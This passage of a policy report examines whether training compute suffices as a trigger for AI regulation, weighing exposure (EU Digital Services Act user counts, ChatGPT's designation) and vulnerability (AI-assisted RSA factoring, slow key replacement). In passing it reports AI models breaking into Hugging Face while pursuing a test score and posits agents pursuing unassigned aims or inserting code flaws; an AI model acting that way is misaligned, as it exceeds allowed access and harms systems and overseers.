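Price can affect a model's reach as much as capability does. In August 2024, OpenAI said that use of its API had doubled since it released GPT-4o mini, a cheaper model, about five weeks earlier. Willison (2024), a software developer, learned from OpenAI's head of product for the API that the number of tokens had doubled, so existing customers may have just used more. The news report that Willison quoted also called the new model smarter, so capability may have contributed. But OpenAI was already selling the larger GPT-4o, and the doubling came after it released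 the smaller model.

This result is unsurprising because developers can use the same amount of training compute for models of different sizes. A developer can spend 10^25 operations training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of data, or one with 50 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller model costs about half as much to run, so companies may put it into free products for which the larger one would have been too expensive.

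A still smaller model could reach millions of people without coming near any threshold. Training 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the EU's figure. Suppose a free health app uses this model to answer one question a month for each of 50 million people. If one answer in 100,000 injures someone, the app injures 500 people a month. A frontier model that makes such mistakes a tenth as often, and answers one question a month for each of two million subscribers, injures two. The compute threshold would cover the frontier model but not the one in the app. The frontier model could easily be the more dangerous one, though, for help with a sophisticated cyberattack.

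A powerful model can have no public users. One of the two models in the Hugging Face intrusion was unreleased. A developer may use such a model to work on its own code, its training runs and the systems that protect its weights. If the model inserts a flaw into a product's code, the flaw may later reach everyone who uses that product, even if the model never leaves the company.

This model would have a user count of zero, but a compute threshold could apply to it before anyone ran it. That is an advantage of compute, provided the threshold is set low enough. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could combine training compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used models. That would cover the health app, but it would still miss an unreleased model that reached the frontier with relatively little compute, since neither number would be high.

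### Before and after release

User numbers, unlike training compute, are unknown before release, so Heim and Koessler conclude that these numbers can't serve as an initial filter, even if they become useful afterwards. For general-purpose systems, the severe uncertainty that Zanotti and colleagues describe can continue after release, because more and more people start using the systems for very different tasks.

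The average number of people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search feature each month grew to more than 16 times its earlier level in about two years, which shows how little time a regulator may have. OpenAI publishes this number itself. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives 11.2 million as of 31 October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* gives the next figure, published in October 2025, as 120.4 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

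OpenAI changed the models behind ChatGPT during those two years, so better models may explain some of the growth. But exposure can rise just as quickly when the model stays the same. A phone manufacturer could add it to 100 million phones in one software update. In the hospital, an administrator could, in a few seconds, change the model's access from reading orders to placing them, and neither the developer nor the regulator would necessarily hear about it.

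The timing problem is smaller for a company that already has a large audience. Before OpenAI trains a new model for ChatGPT, it can expect hundreds of millions of people to use the model soon after release, though it can't predict every use. A new company has no existing audience to base an estimate on. The publisher of an open-weight model may have little idea of the model's reach even a year after release.

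### The EU's threshold of 45 million users

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, already has a threshold based on exposure. It places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to the Act's preamble, in the text published by the Council of the EU, this is equivalent to 10% of the EU's population, and a service of this size may have a disproportionate impact. The figure therefore represents a share of the population, not a particular amount of harm.

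The Act counts "active recipients". Anyone who views or hears information on the service at least once in the month counts, even if they have no account and click on nothing. Where possible, the provider should count a person who uses both the website and the app only once. The provider averages the monthly totals over six months.

This average can lag well behind a fast-growing service. Suppose a new chatbot gains 15 million users every month. It reaches 45 million users in its third month, but its average over the first five months and the month before launch is only 37.5 million. The average doesn't pass 45 million until the sixth month, when the chatbot has 90 million users. The Act partly allows for this by letting authorities ask fast-growing services for more frequent reports.

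Counting the people exposed is also difficult. Zalando, an online clothing shop, sells its own goods and hosts sales by other merchants, and only the hosting part is a platform under the Act. Zalando used the value of those merchants' sales to estimate that about 30 million people were exposed to their information. The Commission used the total for the whole site, more than 83 million. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission, because Zalando could not show which visitors had seen only its own products, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025).

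The choice of method decided whether Zalando was above or below the threshold. By contrast, two competent engineers counting the operations in the same training run should get similar answers if they agree on which stages to include. The Zalando ruling offers a practical way to handle missing data, which is to assume the larger figure unless the company can support a smaller one. This also gives companies a reason to keep better records.

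LinkedIn reports 45.2 million users who log in and 132.5 million visits by people who don't, in the list of designated services that the European Commission updated on 6 November 2026. The first number is barely above the threshold. The second is almost three times as high, but one person can make many visits. The Commission takes most of the figures in its list from the companies, but reserves the right to question how they calculated them.

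Once the Commission designates a service, the company has four months to comply with the extra duties. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, health, fundamental rights and elections. It must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. By the time of the November list, the Commission had fined X €120 million, the shopping platform Temu €200 million and its competitor AliExpress €550 million under the Act.

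The user count only selects services for this closer study. In the risk assessment, the company must consider how severe and how probable each harm is. The preamble suggests looking at how many people the harm could affect, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. The DSA uses exposure as a screening filter, much as Heim and Koessler would use compute.

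Unlike training compute, exposure can fall. In May 2025 the Commission ended its designation of Stripchat, an adult video site, after finding that it had fewer than 45 million users, and the extra duties lapsed four months later. A model that crosses a compute threshold stays regulated even if everyone stops using it, unless the regulator raises the threshold or grants an exemption.

### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

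The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that this was the first time the Commission had placed an AI chatbot under these rules. ChatGPT was still the only stand-alone chatbot on the November list.

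The Act can also cover AI that is part of another designated service, even if the AI has no designation of its own. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes how the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using its right to data from Google to study whether AI summaries in search results take readers away from news sites.

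The Commission designated ChatGPT ten months after OpenAI published a figure of 120.4 million users, more than two and a half times the threshold. When OpenAI reported about 159 million users in April 2026, the Commission was still deciding whether the rules applied (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). The January deadline falls more than fourteen months after the October figure.

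Most of the difficulty was legal, because the Act covers platforms and search engines and its drafters finished it before ChatGPT existed. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a service that writes an answer instead of listing links is a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine had made a similar case in 2023, noting that the Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and that ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web. The user figures were available long before the Commission decided how to classify ChatGPT. A trigger that applied to any AI service above a certain size would have avoided this delay, though lawmakers would still have had to define an AI service.

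The official count includes only people who use ChatGPT's search. Someone who asks about a drug dose and gets an answer without a web search does not add to the count. Vermeulen and Lemoine say search users are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU, but there are 185.6 million of them, equal to about 41% of the population. Leaving out the other users did not affect whether ChatGPT passed the user threshold, but it could affect the result for a smaller chatbot that rarely searches the web.

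It is also unclear how far OpenAI's new duties extend to ordinary conversations. The Commission's decision does not appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission rejects that reading, the rules could apply to a wrong dose that ChatGPT found on a website but not to the same dose if ChatGPT made it up.

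The Act's user count excludes some affected people by design. A newspaper whose articles ChatGPT summarises is not an active recipient, because the Council of the EU's text excludes the owners of websites that a search engine indexes. The newspaper may still lose readers. The risk assessment should consider this loss, since media pluralism is among the rights it covers, but only services with enough active recipients have to do an assessment.

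A count of users works least well for measuring the reach of agents. The Act allows providers to leave out automated users such as bots where they can do so without extra tracking. That is sensible for measuring how many people see a website, but an agent that can change every drug order in a hospital adds at most one person to the count, and may add nobody.

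## Vulnerability: how easily the people and systems in reach are harmed

Two hospitals can connect the same model to the same kind of ordering system and still face different risks. If only one has a pharmacist who checks every order, the model's wrong doses will hurt more patients at the other. Even a complete description of the training run wouldn't reveal which hospital has the pharmacist.

A vulnerability can also be much older than the model that reveals it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had led researchers at each company to discover weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet services rely on. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so they existed long before the models. The models' skill at finding them belongs under hazard, and the weaknesses belong under vulnerability. A regulator might have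 predicted from training compute that a model would be good at mathematics, but not that this particular mathematics was weak.

Using a model can make people more or less vulnerable. Doctors who rely on one for years may get worse at noticing a wrong dose, while a security team may use one to repair software faster. These changes happen after training and depend on how people use the model, so the training records don't show them.

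### Susceptibility and coping capacity

Vulnerability has two parts. Susceptibility is how likely a hazard is to do harm once it reaches someone or something. Coping capacity is the ability to limit the damage and recover. Unpatched software makes a hospital susceptible to a cyberattack, while backups and a practised response team help it cope.

Suppose an attack on one hospital succeeds 10% of the time, because its staff install security patches promptly. It has no usable backups, so a successful attack leaves it without patient records for 30 days. An attack on a second hospital succeeds 30% of the time, but that hospital can restore its records in two days. The expected loss per attack is 3 days of access to records at the first hospital and 0.6 days at the second. An inspector who checked only for unpatched software would wrongly conclude that the second hospital was more vulnerable.

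When a chatbot gives bad advice, the users most susceptible to harm include people who rely on it and have nobody else to ask. Their coping capacity may depend on whether a relative notices that something is wrong or a crisis line is open at night.

Averages can hide susceptibility when an attacker can choose the target. Suppose ten companies sell made-to-order DNA. Nine of them screen their orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones, and the tenth doesn't screen at all. The industry would catch 85.5% of dangerous orders placed at random, but none from an attacker who knew which company to use. If an attack followed, the number of deaths would depend partly on coping capacity, which is also specific to the threat. A stockpile of antibiotics would help against anthrax, which is caused by a bacterium, but not against a new virus.

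### The factoring of RSA-896

RSA is a method of encryption and digital signature whose security depends on how hard it is to factor large numbers. Each user publishes the product of two secret primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them takes an enormous amount of computation if the product is long enough. Anyone who recovers them can calculate the user's private key, then read messages meant for that user and forge the user's signature.

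On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number with 270 decimal digits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the number and its two prime factors. The number came from a public list of challenges and protected nothing, so factoring it harmed nobody. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips also used to train AI models. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or about 1,100 GPUs running continuously.

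Claude helped one person run this computation, using a known mathematical method and chips that would otherwise have been idle. The computation would not count towards any training threshold, because it didn't train a model.

Weis said that 1024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of GPUs, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. A rough calculation supports this. For a number n, the work that the best known general method requires grows approximately as:

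work ∝ exp(1.92 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, or about 900 GPU-years. Weis's 1,100 GPUs would need about ten months, and a fleet of 10,000 would need about a month. The real time could be longer, because one stage of the method is hard to divide among many chips. It could also be shorter. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, had found a more efficient way to factor such keys.

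By the same formula, breaking a 2048-bit key, the usual minimum today, takes tens of billions of times as much work as breaking RSA-896. Kovacs described 2048-bit keys as still secure. Less than a month later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The agency cited recent discoveries by AI companies. The companies haven't said which methods are weak, but Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other common family of public-key methods (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials said there was no immediate threat. The formula gives the work required by the best published method, so it doesn't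 account for any better method that remains unpublished.

### Who still uses short keys

The danger from factoring 1024-bit numbers depends on who still relies on them, and public websites mostly don't. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, notes that the web's certificate system, which lets a browser check that it has reached the right site, abandoned 1024-bit RSA more than a decade ago. As of September 2026, McPherrin did not know of anyone who had factored a key of that size, so the change came at least ten years before it became urgent.

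Email is further behind. Many domains sign outgoing messages using a system called DKIM, so that the recipient's mail service can detect forgeries. The standard's 2018 update requires RSA keys of at least 1024 bits and only recommends 2048. Some old devices are even harder to fix, because the manufacturer built in the key that the devices use to check software updates.

The table shows four places where a 1024-bit key might be used, what an attacker could do with its factors in each, and whether the owner could limit the harm by replacing the key.

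| Use of the key | What the attacker gains | Does replacing the key help? |
|---|---|---|
| A public website's certificate | Almost nothing, since modern browsers reject keys this short | The web has already replaced them |
| Signing a company's email | The ability to send forged messages that pass the signature check | Yes, and the owner can do it by changing a public record |
| Checking updates on an old device | The ability to sign malicious software that the device will accept | Yes, but the owner may have to replace the device |
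| Encrypting a file that someone has already copied | The contents of the file | No, because the copy still uses the old key |

Even key length doesn't determine how vulnerable a key's owner is. In September, researchers including Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego, showed that they could forge 1024-bit RSA signatures without factoring the key, using a university's computers for a few months and no AI. The attack works only on systems that use "blind" signatures, where the signer approves a message without seeing it, according to Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026), which quotes *Ars Technica*'s report. Of two companies with keys of the same length, one could therefore be vulnerable to this attack and the other not, and neither could find out which it was by studying an AI model.

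### How fast owners make repairs

AI may speed up finding flaws and designing repairs far more than installing them. Anthropic and OpenAI know exactly what their models found and employ highly skilled engineers, but they still expect to need until the first half of 2027 to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography. Their critical systems will finish earlier. Before the discoveries, they had planned to take several years.

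Owners with less reason to hurry can take much longer. Between 2006 and 2008, a faulty version of the encryption software in the Debian operating system generated keys from a set so small that anyone can now reproduce them all. In *DKIM was introduced at a very unlucky time* (robin, 2026), a researcher reported that dozens of domains still sign email with these weak keys. *A 2008 Debian Crypto Bug Still Lets Anyone Forge Email* (Faisal, 2026) counts 96 among the web's million most popular domains, including those of a major standards organisation and a government health department. The researcher emailed most of the affected operators before publishing. The count then fell from 101 to 96, so about one in twenty fixed the problem.

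These operators are unusual because they had already ignored the problem for 18 years, and they account for only 96 domains in a million. But an attacker needs only one badly maintained domain that people trust, and a health department's is a good one to impersonate. Exploiting the flaw didn't require AI, so these domains would be equally easy to attack with a model of any size.

Repair goes faster when owners don't have to remember to do it. Ristić (2026) reports in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* that from March 2029, website certificates will last no more than 47 days. Software will request and install the replacements, and a related system can make it replace a certificate early. Repair was slower in 1999, when the browser maker Netscape shipped a certificate authority's 512-bit key. McPherrin recounts that researchers factored another number of that length later that year, but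 Netscape didn't remove the key until 2002.

Replacing keys frequently can also defeat a slow attack. If an attacker needs ten months to factor a key and the owner changes it every 47 days, the key will stop working more than eight months before the attacker finishes. This protects against forged signatures, but it doesn't stop the attacker from reading old encrypted files.

People outside the AI industry can measure some kinds of vulnerability cheaply and on a large scale. The scan of email domains, for example, was possible because the keys are public. A scan can't show whether a hospital has tested its backups, though. For that and most other kinds of vulnerability, a regulator has to ask the owners, carry out inspections or consult experts.

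### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors were to each of 24 AI risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

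The experts thought the most vulnerable groups were people who use AI and people affected by it without using it, such as employees subject to its decisions. Both groups had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers mostly had medians of 3 or 4, since they can face lawsuits and regulation but seldom suffer the direct harm. Companies that supply computing and data had a median of 2 for most risks, although the experts thought them more vulnerable to a few, including cyberattacks.

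Information, finance and national security ranked as the most vulnerable sectors. Health care received a median score of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and unsafe reliance on AI.

The experts gave the main responsibility for reducing the risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave affected members of the public only minimal or moderate responsibility for most risks. One expert argued that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks.

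A survey like this can show what informed people believe and where they disagree, and it can give a regulator a reasonable list of sectors to inspect first. It can't show how susceptible a particular bank or hospital is. Most of the participants specialised in AI risk, so they may know less about how banks recover from a failed payment system. A rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much vulnerability as a rating of 2, so the ratings can't be used as quantities in a calculation. The study's definition of vulnerability also includes exposure, so a regulator who combined the ratings with a separate figure for exposure would count exposure twice.

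The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 but only 14% of those with a median of 3. The definition of consensus probably explains part of this difference. It required at least 90% of responses to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly. When the median is 5, at least half of the experts must have chosen 5, so the second requirement is already close to being met, whereas the median can be 3 even if few experts chose 3. Experts may also find extreme cases easier to recognise.

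The study describes disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, meaning that better evidence could resolve it. The survey had no questions about which protective measures would work. It also predates the cryptographic discoveries by a year, so some of the experts might now rate the vulnerability of finance or national security to cyberattacks differently.

### The case for adapting

Bernardi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that governments should do more to prepare society for dangerous AI capabilities. Controlling which models exist and who can use them becomes harder as more developers learn to build them, and such controls also block beneficial uses. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread.

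An AI capability is developed, spreads and is used, and its use can cause an initial harm that has wider effects. People can intervene at three points after the capability has spread. Laws against fraud may discourage someone from using a model to cheat pensioners. If that fails, a bank can block the suspicious payment, and if the payment goes through, the bank can refund the customer. In this report's terms, the law lowers the hazard, the block lowers susceptibility and the refund is coping capacity.

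In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a shoe advertiser from someone trying to steal passwords, because the wording may be identical and the harmful part may be on the website that the email links to. An email filter that also checks links is one example of the defences they propose.

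Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive when a harmful plan consists of harmless parts, but less so when the model's answer is itself dangerous, such as detailed help with a weapon-making step that the attacker could not have managed alone. It is weaker still when nobody is misusing the model. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face because of their own behaviour, and a weaker tendency to pursue a test score by any means would have helped even if Hugging Face's defences had been no better. A model's properties therefore still matter, even though the argument shows that they aren't enough to make it safe.

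Cryptography provides a good example of successful adaptation. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. No production system was affected. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that HAWK was not yet a standard. People could therefore still choose a different scheme when the weakness was found.

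In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green wrote that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because cryptographers were still considering many possible standards. At best, the methods that survived AI attacks would deserve more confidence. The same skill is far more dangerous when AI finds a flaw in a method that half the world already uses, as the December announcement suggests happened a few months later.

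### When adaptation comes too late

Some harms happen before anyone can adapt, or can't be undone afterwards. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Eisele gives the example of a company that sends a partner a design every Friday and needs each one to stay secret for ten years. Michele Mosca, a mathematician who works on quantum computing, has a rule of thumb for such cases. There is a problem if:

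years needed to replace the encryption + years the data must stay secret > years until attackers can break it

Suppose the company needs one year to replace its encryption, and attackers will be able to break the old method four years from now. Adding that one year to the ten years the designs must stay secret gives 11, which exceeds 4, so anyone who copied the designs will be able to read them at least six years too early. Replacing the encryption immediately would protect future designs but not those already copied. Similarly, a pathogen can spread across continents before anyone has made enough vaccine.

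Other defences may be impossible to build. Green is optimistic, except that we might live in "Minicrypt", the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which some forms of encryption work but public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely, cannot exist. RSA would then have no lasting replacement. Nobody has shown that we live in such a world. Anthropic and OpenAI say in their announcement that the new post-quantum standards don't have the weaknesses their models found.

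There is also some concern about the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, discusses a separate attack on problems related to the standards' mathematics. The attack needs a large quantum computer and far more computation than methods already known to be impractical, but the group expects someone to improve it soon. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that owners can replace any one method quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, similarly considers the ability to switch methods a better sign of readiness than faith in any one of them. This ability is a form of coping capacity, and it helps even when nobody knows which method will fail next.

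Adaptation also takes time, and developers can provide it by keeping control of the model. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. If the same discoveries had been made with a model whose weights were public, criminals could have started looking for the weaknesses on the same day as defenders. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on development, and this case supports that view. It also supports an early compute threshold, because a duty to guard a model against theft has to begin before anyone knows what the model can be used to find.

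### What this means for triggers

When targets are equally vulnerable to every model, their vulnerability can't help a regulator decide which model is more dangerous. Suppose one model would lead to 10 serious attacks on hospitals a year and another to 20. If 40% of attacks succeed, the models cause 4 and 8 break-ins a year. If the hospitals improve their defences and only 10% succeed, the models cause 1 and 2. The second model is twice as dangerous in both cases, so a test that only ranks models could ignore the hospitals' defences.

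A trigger usually has to set the level at which duties begin, as well as rank models. If the public will accept no more than two break-ins a year from any one model, both models are unacceptable with the poor defences and acceptable with the better ones. The right threshold therefore depends on vulnerability, which changes how much capability a society can tolerate.

Vulnerability can also depend on whom a model reaches. A chatbot for lonely teenagers and a coding assistant for professional programmers could use identical weights and give equally bad advice, but the teenagers are more likely to follow it and be harmed. Defences also differ between harm pathways, so a society may be able to tolerate more AI skill at breaking codes than at biology, or the reverse.

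A regulator could use evidence about repairs to decide when to relax or tighten a trigger. If most banks and hospitals finish replacing their cryptography in 2028, the ability to break RSA will matter less, except for old files and the owners who haven't finished. If the regulator relaxed its rules on the average completion date, those owners would face more capable models while still using their old keys.

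## How the three factors combine, and when compute alone is enough

Because hazard, exposure and vulnerability multiply, the less capable of two models can be the more dangerous one. Hendrycks and Mazeika's notional equation, R = H × E × V, is enough to show this. Suppose an analyst scores two models on each factor for the same kind of harm:

model A: 8 × 1 × 2 = 16

model B: 2 × 20 × 2 = 80

Model A has four times the hazard of model B, but B has twenty times the exposure and therefore five times the risk. A regulator who ranked the two by hazard would examine A first.

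These scores are only an illustration. The ranking assumes that a score of 8 means four times as much hazard as a score of 2, but on most scoring scales it means only that the hazard is worse. If each extra point meant ten times as much hazard, A's hazard would be a million times B's, and the same scores would make A far more dangerous than B. Multiplication makes sense only for quantities with units, such as attacks a year and the share of attacks that succeed.

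### How closely compute can follow risk

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log R = log H + log E + log V

We can use this to work out how closely training compute would follow risk across a large number of models. All the inputs here are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the logarithm of compute has a correlation of 0.8 with log hazard and is unrelated to exposure and vulnerability, and that the three factors are also unrelated to each other. Then:

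correlation of compute with risk = 0.8 × √(variance of log H ÷ variance of log R)

The variance of log R is the sum of the three factors' variances. Compute tracks only the part that comes from hazard, so any variation in exposure or vulnerability weakens its correlation with log R.

Suppose log hazard, in base ten, has a variance of 1, so that a model's hazard is typically about ten times higher or lower than the middle value. For an epidemic, exposure and vulnerability might hardly differ between models. If the log of each has a variance of 0.1 (a factor of about two), the correlation between log compute and log risk is 0.8 ÷ √1.2, or about 0.73. For harm to chatbot users, one model may reach a thousand people and another a billion. If log exposure has a variance of 2.25 (a factor of about 32) and log vulnerability 0.5 (a factor of about five), the correlation is 0.8 ÷ √3.75, or about 0.41.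 Compute then accounts for 53% of the variation in log risk for the epidemic and 17% for harm to chatbot users.

The factors are probably related. If more capable chatbots attract more users, compute will partly predict exposure too. With a correlation of 0.4 between log hazard and log exposure, and compute linked to exposure only through hazard, the chatbot figure rises from 0.41 to about 0.58. But if developers offer their most dangerous models to the fewest people, so that the correlation is −0.4, the figure falls to 0.20.

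A correlation describes how well compute ranks all the models, but a threshold can also fail by missing the few that matter most. Suppose there are 1,000 models, 20 of them are dangerous enough to worry about, and a regulator examines the 100 with the most compute. If the logarithms follow bell curves, the regulator will find about 15 of the 20 in the epidemic case but only seven or eight in the chatbot case. To find 14 in the chatbot case, the regulator would have to examine about 300 models. A low threshold can therefore make up for a weak correlation, but it requires examining many more models.

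### How far the line should move

Rearranging the product gives the hazard at which a model becomes too risky:

H* = R* ÷ (E × V)

R* is the most risk the public will tolerate. For example, the public might accept at most two break-ins a year at its hospitals because of any one model. With exposure held constant, a model would reach that limit at 20 serious attacks a year if 10% of attacks succeed, but at only five if 40% succeed.

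To turn H* into an amount of compute, a regulator has to know how hazard grows with compute. Suppose it grows with the square root, so that a model needs four times the compute to be twice as hazardous. The compute threshold is then proportional to 1 ÷ (E × V)². If the hospitals' defences get worse and the share of successful attacks rises fourfold, the threshold should fall sixteenfold, even though the models have not changed. It would go from 10^26 operations to about 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold.

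How far the threshold should move depends heavily on the assumption that hazard grows with the square root of compute. If hazard grew in proportion to compute, the threshold would only have to fall fourfold. If hazard grew with the fourth root, the threshold would have to fall 256-fold. The more slowly hazard grows with compute, the more a change in society's defences should move the threshold. Better algorithms also lower the threshold, since it then takes fewer operations to produce the same hazard.

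Other industries have chosen values of R*, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give several examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups, such as people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

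AI companies did not seem to have any such limits in 2024. California's law has since specified how large a catastrophe must be to count as one, but it sets no numerical limit on the acceptable probability. Setting one would mean deciding how to weigh a model's benefits and the cost of safety measures against possible deaths, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide that.

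They recommend a procedure much like the formula. A company or regulator first decides the most risk it will accept, then uses a model of how harm occurs to find the capability level at which risk would exceed that limit. It then relies mainly on this capability threshold, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision.

### The case for ignoring exposure and vulnerability

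If a new engineered pathogen spreads around the world, everyone is exposed to it and defences against it are equally weak, whichever model helped to make it. E × V is then the same for every model, so all the differences in risk come from hazard. In the calculation above, the variances of exposure and vulnerability fall to zero, and compute's correlation with risk rises to 0.8. A regulator can then rely on compute alone if it predicts hazard well enough.

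This argument fits the purpose of the laws quite well, since California's is mostly about catastrophes. It also lets a regulator who expects everyone to be exposed and nearly defenceless set a single fixed threshold by putting the highest plausible value of E × V into the formula, without surveying hospitals every year. The argument has three premises, though, and some are weaker than others.

The premise that everyone is exposed is nearly true for a pandemic but less so for a computer worm, a malicious program that spreads between machines by itself. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files in 2017, infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours before someone triggered a kill switch in its code. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, note that it worked only on Windows 8 and earlier, which ran on about 400 million of the world's roughly two billion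 computers. But which computers a worm can reach depends on the flaw it exploits. Two models that can find the same flaw put the same computers at risk, so exposure still doesn't help a regulator choose between them.

The premise fails for loss of control. One model may run as thousands of agents with access to companies' servers, while an equally capable one runs only in a laboratory. If both started pursuing aims that nobody gave them, the agents could do much more damage than the laboratory model before anyone stopped them. The premise also fails for bad advice from chatbots.

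The premise about defences holds for models released at the same time but not for models released a year apart. In the 2021 attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software, owners had patched 80% of servers ten days after the patch's release and more than 92% after 23 days. An attacker who waited those extra 13 days had fewer than half as many unpatched servers to target. Halstead and Righetti expect better AI tools for finding and exploiting flaws to increase the risk from worms in the first weeks or months, while people are still installing patches. They think defenders might start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as software that companies have checked with AI replaces older software. The first model to reach a given level of skill may therefore be considerably more dangerous than the tenth, even if the two are identical. Defences against pathogens probably improve more slowly, so the premise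 is more reliable for them.

Compute has become a worse guide to hazard as algorithms have improved, and it doesn't reflect how a developer releases a model, which affects how many malicious users the model can help. Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, about one hypothetical model under three release policies:

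- The developer publishes the weights with no safeguards.
- The developer keeps the weights and adds safeguards against misuse.
- The developer publishes the weights after giving selected defenders four months with the model.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected less risk from worms under either of the last two policies, though respondents disagreed widely about how much less. The model's training compute would be the same under all three policies. The argument from universal exposure therefore supports a hazard-only trigger much better than a compute-only one.

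Compute alone is probably enough to decide, before training, which general-purpose models to test for help with a pandemic weapon. The threshold has to be low enough to catch efficiently trained models, and small models specialised in biology need a different rule. Compute alone is not enough to choose between two chatbots or to decide how closely a company should supervise its agents.

### When attackers choose the weakest target

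The product can mislead even when every number in it is correct. Suppose attackers make 50 serious attacks a year on a group of hospitals. Attacks succeed 40% of the time against the half with poor defences and 10% of the time against the half with good ones. An analyst who multiplies the 50 attacks by the average success rate of 25% expects 12.5 break-ins. But the attackers aim 45 of the attacks at the poorly defended hospitals, so the true figure is 18 break-ins there plus 0.5 at the others, or 18.5. A second group of hospitals also faces 50 attacks, and 30% succeed at every hospital, which gives 15 break-ins. Comparing 12.5 with 15, the analyst would wrongly send help to the second group.

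Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised the security formula for ignoring correlations of this kind. Cox also objected that the risks it gives for the parts of a group don't sum to the risk it gives for the whole. In the example, an analyst who treats each half of the first group separately gets 18.5 break-ins, and one who treats the whole group at once gets 12.5. A defender also can't tell from a list of risk scores how best to divide a budget, because the scores don't show how attackers would react to the spending. Cox preferred a two-level calculation, in which the defender works out the attackers' best response to each possible plan and then picks the plan that does best against it.

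The response is hard to predict because attackers may know things that the defender doesn't. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine attackers who can carry out one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000.

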